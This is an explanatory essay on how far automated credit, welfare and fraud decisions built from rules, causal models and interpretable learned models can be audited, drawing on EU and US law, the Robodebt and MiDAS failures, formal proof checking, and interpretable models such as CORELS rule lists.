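# Auditability of Symbolic and Causal AI Components in High-Stakes Decisions

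## What an audit of an automated decision has to establish

An automated decision is auditable if an independent person can check how the system reached it and whether it was right, using the records and access they actually have. Computer systems now help banks decide who gets a loan, public agencies who gets a benefit and hospitals who gets a treatment. A regulator, a court or the person a decision went against may later have to check it.

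Many automated decision systems contain neural networks, whose inner workings are hard for people to follow. An older approach uses explicit rules, logical axioms or causal models, and its supporters expect people to be able to inspect the resulting systems. Whether they are right depends on what an audit has to establish. Such systems are usually praised as "transparent", but that word covers several different properties.

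### Basic terms

A decision is high-stakes when it changes a person's legal position, or has a similarly large effect on their money, health, liberty or access to services, so that a mistake does serious harm and is hard to undo. Refusing someone a mortgage is one example.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single weight, so a person can read every weight and still not know which feature of an input led to the output.

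A symbolic component is a part of a system that applies explicit rules or logic to named facts. If the fact is "age: 17" and the rule is "no credit under 18", the refusal follows in one step, which a log can store in words a person understands. A neurosymbolic system joins a neural network to a symbolic component.

A logical derivation starts from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Fixed rules of inference determine what else follows, and anyone who accepts the axioms and the rules has to accept every conclusion. A correct derivation therefore does not establish whether the axioms are true.

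A structural causal model is a causal model written as a set of equations. Each equation has the form X = f(causes of X, U), where U stands for unobserved factors that affect X and do not appear elsewhere in the model. These equations can help answer causal questions that a statistical association cannot settle. For example, the default rate among borrowers who have low interest rates can differ widely from the default rate that would result if the lender cut everyone's interest rate, because lenders give low rates to people they already trust.

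Three more terms concern the check itself. A trace is a record of the inputs, steps and versions that produced one decision, complete enough to replay it. Most logs are much less complete, and an entry may contain only a date, a customer number and the word "refused". A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it turns inputs into outputs by examining the model itself. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output, rather than merely sounding plausible.

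A model can be interpretable without its decisions being auditable. A ten-line scoring formula is easy to interpret, but nobody outside the lender can audit its decisions if the lender keeps the formula secret, and nobody at all can if the lender has discarded the inputs. Auditability depends on the model, the records and the auditor's access to them, so it can differ between auditors.

### A refused loan

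Take a lender whose system has two parts. A neural network processes an applicant's bank statements and outputs an answer to one question, "stable income: yes or no". A rule then combines that answer with the applicant's debts, counted here as monthly repayments:

refuse if (stable income = no) and (debts ÷ income > 40%)

The applicant is a freelance translator who earns an average of €3,000 a month. The lender's records show repayments of €1,350 a month, which is 45% of her income. The network outputs "no", both conditions hold, and the lender refuses her application. She complains, and an auditor takes up the case. The rule needs both conditions, so an error in either would be enough to undo the refusal.

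### Four questions

The auditor may be asking any of four things.

1. What happened? Can somebody else take the recorded inputs and versions, run the system again and get the same refusal?
2. Why did it happen? Which computation produced the refusal, and on which features of the inputs did it depend?
3. Was it justified? Was the rule one that the lender was entitled to apply, and were the facts that went into it true?
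4. Will the system be right next time? How often will it err on applicants who have not yet applied?

Suppose the lender kept the statements, the network's exact weights and the version of the rule. The auditor can rerun everything and get the same "no", 45% and refusal, which establishes what happened. The rule's two conditions also show why it produced a refusal. But rerunning the network only repeats its "no", without showing what in twelve months of bank statements led to it. If the network is a language model that picks its words partly at random, the auditor also needs the random seed to repeat the result. If an outside firm hosted the model and has since withdrawn that version, the auditor can't rerun it.

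Knowing why a system gave an output does not show that the output is justified. One of the translator's loans, at €300 a month, ended in March, but the debt register was out of date, and her true ratio is 35%. Every step of the rule is visible and correctly executed, but the refusal is wrong. The rule may also be at fault. The lender's written policy might set the limit at 50%, or the law might forbid the criterion. Checking a coded rule against the text behind it is difficult because it means translating prose into logic. For the network, careful work might establish that its answer depended on the number of different payers in a month. That explanation would be faithful, but the criterion would be poor, because a translator with nine regular clients may well have a steadier income than an employee of one failing firm.

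The opposite case is harder to audit. Suppose the translator's income really is unstable, the 45% debt figure is correct, and the policy is lawful, but the network refused her because her bank's statements use a layout that was common among defaulters in the training data. Her file contained good grounds for refusal, which the network did not use. An auditor who compares only the facts, the rule and the result will pass this decision and others like it, until the network refuses an applicant from the same bank who has a steady salary.

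Future accuracy is also a separate matter, because it concerns a population rather than one person. The lender may know from a large test that only 3% of the network's answers are wrong, yet be unable to replay the translator's case because it retrains the network every month and keeps no old weights. Nor can she learn much from the 3% about whether the network was wrong in her case. Conversely, a decision can be replayable, well understood and correct, and the system can still be inaccurate for next year's applicants if a change in how platforms pay freelancers makes their statements unlike those in the training data. Such a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use is called distribution shift.

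Different people need different answers from an audit. A banking supervisor worries mostly about the error rate over the whole loan book. A refused applicant wants to know whether the refusal was justified, and wants an explanation mainly to help judge that. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that without insight into how a system decides, consumers cannot tell whether a decision is justified, find errors or discrimination in it, or challenge it.

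### The EU AI Act

The most detailed duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope. The translator's lender therefore has a high-risk system.

Most of the duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I). The credit rules had been due on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, and delays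 in writing the technical standards contributed to the postponement. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a lender or other operator of a high-risk system already in service only if the system's design changes significantly after the start date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

A rule-based system can still fall under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* includes the definition of an AI system in its annotations, and that definition depends on whether the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital in the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. However, the amending text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces includes a code for "Symbolic AI and expert systems" among the technologies for which a conformity assessor can seek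 designation. A revised Article 10 also provides for high-risk systems built without training on data, and applies the Act's data-quality rules only to their test sets. The lender's 40% rule might well fall outside the definition on its own, but a system that combines it with a trained network falls within it.

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit system is both provider and deployer.

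Record-keeping bears most directly on replay. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and none for credit. Those contents include the times of each use, the reference database and the input that led to a match. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. It suggests practices that would provide part of a trace, including unique identifiers for data sets and for the run that generated a model.

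Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is weaker than replay. A lender that stored the network's answer and the refusal, but not the weights, could argue that it had complied. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs, which typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, do not meet the article where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A perfect replay of the software would not show whether a loan officer had looked at the translator's file for only four seconds before confirming the refusal.

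The European Commission's *Article 13* requires enough transparency for the system's deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions that state the system's tested level of accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it. Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps explain an output. *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversight be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and override the output in any particular case. A loan officer who sees only "stable income: no" can override the output but has very little information for deciding whether to do so.

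The fullest record is the technical documentation, which a provider draws up for authorities and assessors. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents: the version of the system, its general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, the provenance of the training data, signed test reports, and accuracy both overall and for specific groups of people. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extends that option to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. The documentation helps an auditor judge future accuracy and, in part, whether the rule was defensible, but it describes the system and contains no record of the translator's case.

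Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a deployer's decision may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, affects the person legally or to a similarly significant degree, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* quotes a recital that refers to decisions based "mainly" on such output, so the right still applies when a human signs off on the decision.

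It is unclear whether the translator could use the Article 86 right in 2026. The article is not in the postponed part of the Act, so read literally, the right has existed since the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The article also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already grant the same right, and other EU law already grants it for fully automated decisions.

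### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on what this means for credit scoring in case C-203/22. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment of her credit standing by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic, or at least adequate reasons why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing this finding did not know exactly what the firm had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

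The court answered that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. Paragraph 66 of the judgment, which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes, adds that the explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. According to the judgment, merely communicating an algorithm or describing every step of the process in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

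These two requirements are hard to meet together. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, not a plausible story composed afterwards. It must also be intelligible, which rules out the only account of a neural network that is certain to be faithful, its full list of weights and operations. A complete trace is the best possible evidence of what happened, but it fails as an explanation to the customer if it is all she gets.

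The Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. Under the rule in the loan example, the lender would not have refused if debts had been 40% of income or less. For the network, the lender can alter the statements, run them through again and report which alterations change the refusal to an approval. It may find that one more regular payment each month would have been enough. This gives the translator something to contest without her having to see the network's weights. It shows her how the output responds to the input, but whether that response is a sensible measure of stability remains open.

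The Court ruled that a firm that considers the information a protected trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A judge may therefore be able to audit a credit decision much more fully than the person it concerns.

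### Reasons and model risk in the United States

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since long before lenders used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a creditor generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal, a form of "adverse action". The creditor must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the creditor's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient. Under the rule's official commentary, if the creditor used a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and no principal reason may be left out. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

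So the American notice must also be faithful, though it can be much less detailed than the explanation the Court of Justice had in mind. The translator's notice might read "irregular income" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". An auditor can easily check the debt reason against the rule and the register. The income reason is only the lender's label for the network's output. If that output actually depended on the layout of the statements, the notice gives a reason that played no part in the refusal, and the translator would not know, nor, quite possibly, would the lender.

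Bank supervisors approach audits from the institution's side. From 2011 their main guidance was SR 11-7, which covered "model risk", the danger of losses from decisions based on faulty or misused models. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. The agencies may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

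SR 26-2 calls for banks to validate their models, mostly in ways that concern future accuracy. Outcomes analysis compares outputs with what later happened, and monitoring looks for deterioration as products, clients and markets change. In lending, outcomes analysis leaves out refused applicants, who never get the chance to repay or default. A review of "conceptual soundness" examines the design and its assumptions, which comes closer to testing whether the rule was right, though the guidance accepts that interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than a theoretical evaluation for some models. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to bring about changes. The Federal Reserve says the same principles apply to models that banks buy, even if the vendor withholds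 the code, data or methodology.

How much of this applies to the translator's case depends on the definition of a model. A model is a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, and it excludes deterministic rule-based processes and software only if no such theory underpins their design or use. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are novel and rapidly evolving, but other AI models remain covered. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the same guidance to national banks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also announces a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, and rescinds the office's 1997 guidance for examining credit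 scoring models.

In the loan example, a network trained to estimate the probability that an income is stable is very likely a model under SR 26-2. If the lender instead gives the statements to a large language model and asks for a yes or no, it is using generative AI, which the guidance does not cover. The 40% rule is deterministic. If analysts derived the threshold from default statistics, the exclusion for rule-based processes would not apply, although a single comparison of two numbers hardly looks "complex" and may count as simple arithmetic. If a manager picked 40% as a round number, the rule would be excluded, though this version is arguably the one most in need of a challenge. A lender could therefore base the whole refusal on a language model and an arbitrary threshold, neither of which is a model for the purposes of SR 26-2. The guidance leaves controls for such tools to the bank's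 own risk management and governance practices.

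## What a rule-based trace shows and what it leaves out

A rule engine is a program that applies stored rules to stored facts and adds whatever follows to the facts. An engine might hold the lender's refusal rule as three smaller ones:

- R1: ratio = debts ÷ income
- R2: if ratio > 40%, then debt burden = high
- R3: if stable income = no and debt burden = high, then refuse

Many engines use forward chaining, which starts from the facts. The engine finds every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The translator's repayments and income give a ratio, the ratio makes R2 applicable, and R2's conclusion makes R3 applicable. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion, here "refuse". The engine finds a rule that would produce it and treats that rule's conditions as new goals, until it arrives at facts in the file. Either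 way, every conclusion comes from one rule and some particular facts. An engine that stores those links leaves a derivation tree:

```
REFUSE                               by R3
├─ stable income = no                fact: output of the network
└─ debt burden = high                by R2
   └─ ratio = 45%                    by R1
      ├─ debts = €1,350 a month      fact: debt register
      └─ income = €3,000 a month     fact: average from bank statements
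```

An auditor can replay this tree with a calculator and a copy of the rules that applied on the day of the decision. The auditor has to compare the facts at the ends of the branches with documents. Every other step applies a rule, and the auditor can confirm that 1,350 ÷ 3,000 is 0.45, that 45% is more than 40%, and that R3 needs exactly the two conditions below it. R3 decided the case because it is at the root.

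The auditor can just as easily test a changed fact. Without the loan that had already ended, the ratio is 35%, so R2 no longer applies, one of R3's conditions is not met and the refusal no longer follows. The auditor can also calculate how close the case was. At the recorded income, the refusal required repayments above €1,200 a month. The tree does not show whether the lender would otherwise have approved the application, because that depends on rules the tree does not contain.

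The tree is a faithful record of how the engine reached its decision, because the engine can reach "refuse" only by applying a rule, and it stores the rule and the facts as it applies them. This guarantee holds only if the engine itself writes the record and nobody edits it afterwards. It does not cover a letter that an employee or a language model later writes from the tree.

### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

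Programmers used derivations as explanations long before today's neural networks. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, contained several hundred rules for identifying the bacteria behind serious infections and recommending antibiotics. It used backward chaining and prompted the doctor for facts it lacked, such as where a culture came from. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY, and the program displayed in English the rule it was evaluating and the conditions it had already established. A second WHY moved one level up the tree, to the goal that rule served. The doctor could also type HOW to move down the tree and see the rules behind a conclusion.

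MYCIN could not explain why a rule was a good one. In 1983 William Clancey, who had built a teaching program on MYCIN's rules, discussed a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule contained only the age and the prohibition, so a doctor who asked for an explanation was shown only the rule itself.

### The argument for symbolic components

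People who recommend rules for high-stakes decisions often have an argument like this in mind:

1. The trace is complete, so it contains everything that led to the decision.
2. An independent person can check each step.
3. A step that passes the check is a justified step, so a decision made only of such steps is justified.

Versions of this argument appear in both industry and research. *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures* (Porcelli, 2026) presents explicit decision models as a way to make AI agents auditable. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) makes a more careful case, using quality management in drug manufacturing. When a raw material turns out to be contaminated, a formal process model determines which step comes next, and a language model only does the work within a step, such as classifying the severity as minor, major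 or critical. The language model can't skip an approval, because the process model doesn't include that option. But Rombach and colleagues accept that the process engine can only confirm that a classification took place and has the right format, not that it is correct.

This limits the claim that the trace is complete. The translator's tree contains every rule that contributed to her refusal and every fact those rules used, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at "stable income = no", which appears only as a leaf. The trace also omits facts that never reached the engine. Many engines treat an absent fact as false, so a rule that begins "if there is no proof of income" produces the same trace for an applicant who sent nothing and for one whose letter the lender lost.

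### Checking a proof that nobody has read

The claim that each step can be checked is much safer, and it holds even for derivations far too long for a person to read. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof had no conventional paper and consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

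Nobody has to trust whoever wrote a Lean proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a proof counts only if it is accepted by the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean. The kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the step or what reasoning led to it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker checked the whole exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

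Users still have to trust some things, beginning with the checker. AI agents are very effective at finding faults in software, including Lean's kernel, and developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with several additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a consistency proof that rules out programming mistakes in its checking code. Con-ron, a translation into a different programming language, guards against compiler faults, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both languages. But the consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The remaining trust is therefore spread over several programs and one very widely used mathematical assumption, which is much better than trusting 17 million lines.

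A person also needs to read the statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of Lean code looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no proof of it would pass. A misworded statement that happens to be true would be more dangerous, because a valid proof of it could be mistaken for a proof of the intended theorem. This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement is a single line in Lean's mathematics library, experts had vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described such a statement well before the proof existed. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's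 theorem is exactly the library's statement.

None of this lets anyone understand the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it last of three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. Five days after the release, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, still as long as a shelf of books. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) offers a 265-page draft guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others but does not prove those outright.

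Mathematicians can accept a result on these terms because knowing that it is true is valuable even before anyone understands why. But if the lender refused the translator on the basis of a million-step derivation, a computer could certify that the lender had applied its rules correctly, and she would still not know what to contest. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that describing every step is not an adequate explanation.

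A readable summary would help her only if it matched the derivation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined a written proof about fluid flow that OpenAI had announced together with a version checked by computer in Lean. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the check was no evidence for the written argument. A refusal letter can likewise differ from the lender's trace, and replaying the trace will not reveal the difference.

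### Large rule bases

Ordinary rule systems become hard to understand at a much smaller size, because rules interact. Say the lender adds a rule R4, which approves anyone who has banked there for ten years without missing a payment. The translator qualifies, so R4 approves her, but R3 still refuses her. The outcome now depends on whether the engine applies the rule listed first, the more specific rule, or some other method of settling conflicts. If it follows list order and stops at R3, it produces the same tree as before, with no mention of R4. An auditor who reads only the tree will not learn that she would have got the loan if R4 had been listed before R3.

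A thousand rules form 499,500 pairs, and thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways. Computers can search simple rules for conflicts, but someone who knows the policy has to decide which rule should win. This gets harder when the rules come from several authorities. A drug manufacturer may have to satisfy European manufacturing rules, an international standard and the AI Act at once, and Rombach and colleagues write that there is no existing solution for combining formal versions of these.

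Definitions add to what an auditor has to read. Other rules may settle whether "debts" in R1 includes a student loan or half of a joint mortgage. Formal mathematics has the same problem on a larger scale. Xena reports that in a recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the file stating the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines define what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

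### Robodebt

A system can execute a step correctly without that step being justified. Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful, even though its rule fits in a sentence and anyone can follow it.

The scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The system took a person's annual employment income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded repayment of the benefits that the inferred income would have ruled out.

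A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stop working, claim benefits and truthfully report no earnings. The tax records show A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The system would infer A$500 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Replaying the trace would reveal no error, since the tax figure is true, the division is right and A$500 is more than the zero reported. The mistake is assuming that people earn their annual income in equal instalments, which would not be true of the freelance translator either. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

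The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging did not calculate income as Australia's Social Security Act required and that its results were frequently inaccurate. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology". Mortgage Business quotes her report as finding the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and in 2020 agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims.

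Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. The Department of Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy, and some suggested that it was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during that investigation and the other by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government's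 Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful and the Federal Court ruled against it.

### MiDAS

Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, MiDAS, in October 2013 to process unemployment claims and decide whether claimants had committed fraud. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A news report in the AI Incident Database says the state later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and found 93% of them wrong, which amounts to more than 20,000 false accusations. The error rate among the cases it didn't review could have been higher or lower.

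The state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from people's wages or tax refunds. People had 30 days to contest a finding, but Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found many had never received a notice.

One cause was a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records showing that the system often accused people without having all the information it needed. A derivation tree for such an accusation would have listed the facts MiDAS had without showing that others were missing. For most of this period, nobody was actively overseeing the findings.

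### How the failures came to light

People discovered Michigan's errors by looking at the results. Claimants appealed, and the Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings survived. Journalists and lawyers took up individual cases, and a member of Congress pressed for a full review. The 93% figure appeared in December 2016, more than three years after the system started. People could have discovered the errors the same way if MiDAS had been a neural network, because comparing findings with the truth doesn't require reading the rules. Claimants might have defended themselves sooner if they had known why they were accused. A state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016) found that the agency needed to explain its accusations more clearly.

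Robodebt's readable rule did help. Lawyers could see the problem in 2014, before the system had made any decisions, because they could compare a description of the method with the statute. Nobody could have given similar advice about a neural network's weights. Tribunals also rejected averaging in individual cases, many times according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Yet the scheme ran for more than four years. The people who understood the rule lacked the power to stop the scheme, and some people with that power received incomplete or false information.

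Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore concern access. The Commission called for agencies to make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and asked the government to consider a body with power to audit automated decisions. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish significant first-instance rulings on social security, so that one person's successful challenge could help others.

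An explicit rule also made the remedy simpler. Once averaging was known to be unlawful, every debt that depended on it was invalid for the same reason, so the government could cancel those debts together and promise repayment. Michigan, by contrast, had to re-examine its fraud findings to learn which were false. By May 2017 it had repaid $722,093 and was still reviewing the findings (State of Michigan, 2017).

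## Readable learned models and explanations added afterwards

People wrote the rules in MYCIN and Robodebt, but a computer can also learn rules from past cases, and the result is sometimes short enough to read. A learned model too complicated for anyone to follow is called a black box. A lender that uses one can add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces afterwards.

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this practice. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reasons roughly as follows:

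1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box on every input. If it did, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. An explanation that matches only most of the time is untrustworthy, because its reader can't tell whether this case is one of the exceptions.
3. Readable models are often just as accurate, particularly on tables whose columns have a plain meaning, such as age or income.
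4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Even when their outputs match, the explanation may rely on different factors from the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a model that includes race can approximate the scores even if COMPAS may have computed them without it.

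Premise 1 holds only for explanations of a whole model. An explanation of one decision can be much shorter and still exactly true. Rudin describes a readable credit model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, where the one ground that applies to a client is a complete reason for refusing her. A few facts in a client's file would also be a complete reason for a black box's refusal if somebody could prove that they forced it whatever else the file contained. Such proofs exist, though they can take a lot of computation.

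### Rule lists, scorecards and additive models

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS that learned lists like this one from court records:

```
aged 18–20 and male                   → new charge
otherwise, aged 21–22 with 2–3 priors → new charge
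otherwise, more than 3 priors         → new charge
otherwise                             → no new charge
```

"Priors" are earlier offences, and the prediction covers the next two years. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule must correct at least half a percent of the cases to be included. Trying every list would take far too long, so the program builds lists rule by rule and calculates the best score that any continuation of each partial list could reach. If it has already found a complete list that scores as well, it discards the partial list and every list that starts with it. Once no partial lists remain, the program has proved that no list made from the same candidate conditions scores better on the training data than the best one it found.

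The records came from Broward County, Florida, and covered people who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 complete records out of 7,214. They divided these into ten parts, learned a list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The lists were right in 66.5% of cases on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. This gap is far smaller than the variation between the ten tests. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

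COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, and the rule list needs three. However, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so this comparison is mainly an argument against secrecy. The other methods that Angelino and colleagues tried on the same records provide better evidence about complexity. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did not do significantly better than the rule lists either. Perhaps these records contain too little information for a more complicated model to predict better.

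A scorecard adds up points. Suppose the lender replaced its network with a scorecard for "stable income" that gives 2 points for income in at least eleven of the last twelve months, 1 point for three or more payers and −1 for an overdraft, and requires a total of at least 2. The translator has nine clients and no overdraft but was paid in only ten months, so she scores 1 and her income is not classed as stable. She can see that she fell short because of the eleven-month criterion, and she can argue that it is unsuitable for freelancers. Doctors have long made scorecards by hand. Programs can now choose the points, typically whole numbers between −10 and 10, by minimising errors plus a penalty for each item on the card.

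An additive model is more flexible:

score = c + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(age) + …

Each f is a curve learned from data, and a person can inspect the curves one at a time. A common version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), also allows a limited number of terms that combine two features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the contributions to any one prediction are exact because the score is a sum. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the data and that an additive model won one prize.

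### Accuracy on tables, images and text

For tabular data, the main competitors are boosted trees and tabular foundation models. Boosting builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree, but *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that the predictions emerge from the interaction of a great many trees. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a large number of tables, often synthetic ones. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model takes a new table's labelled cases as context and predicts the labels of the rest without further training.

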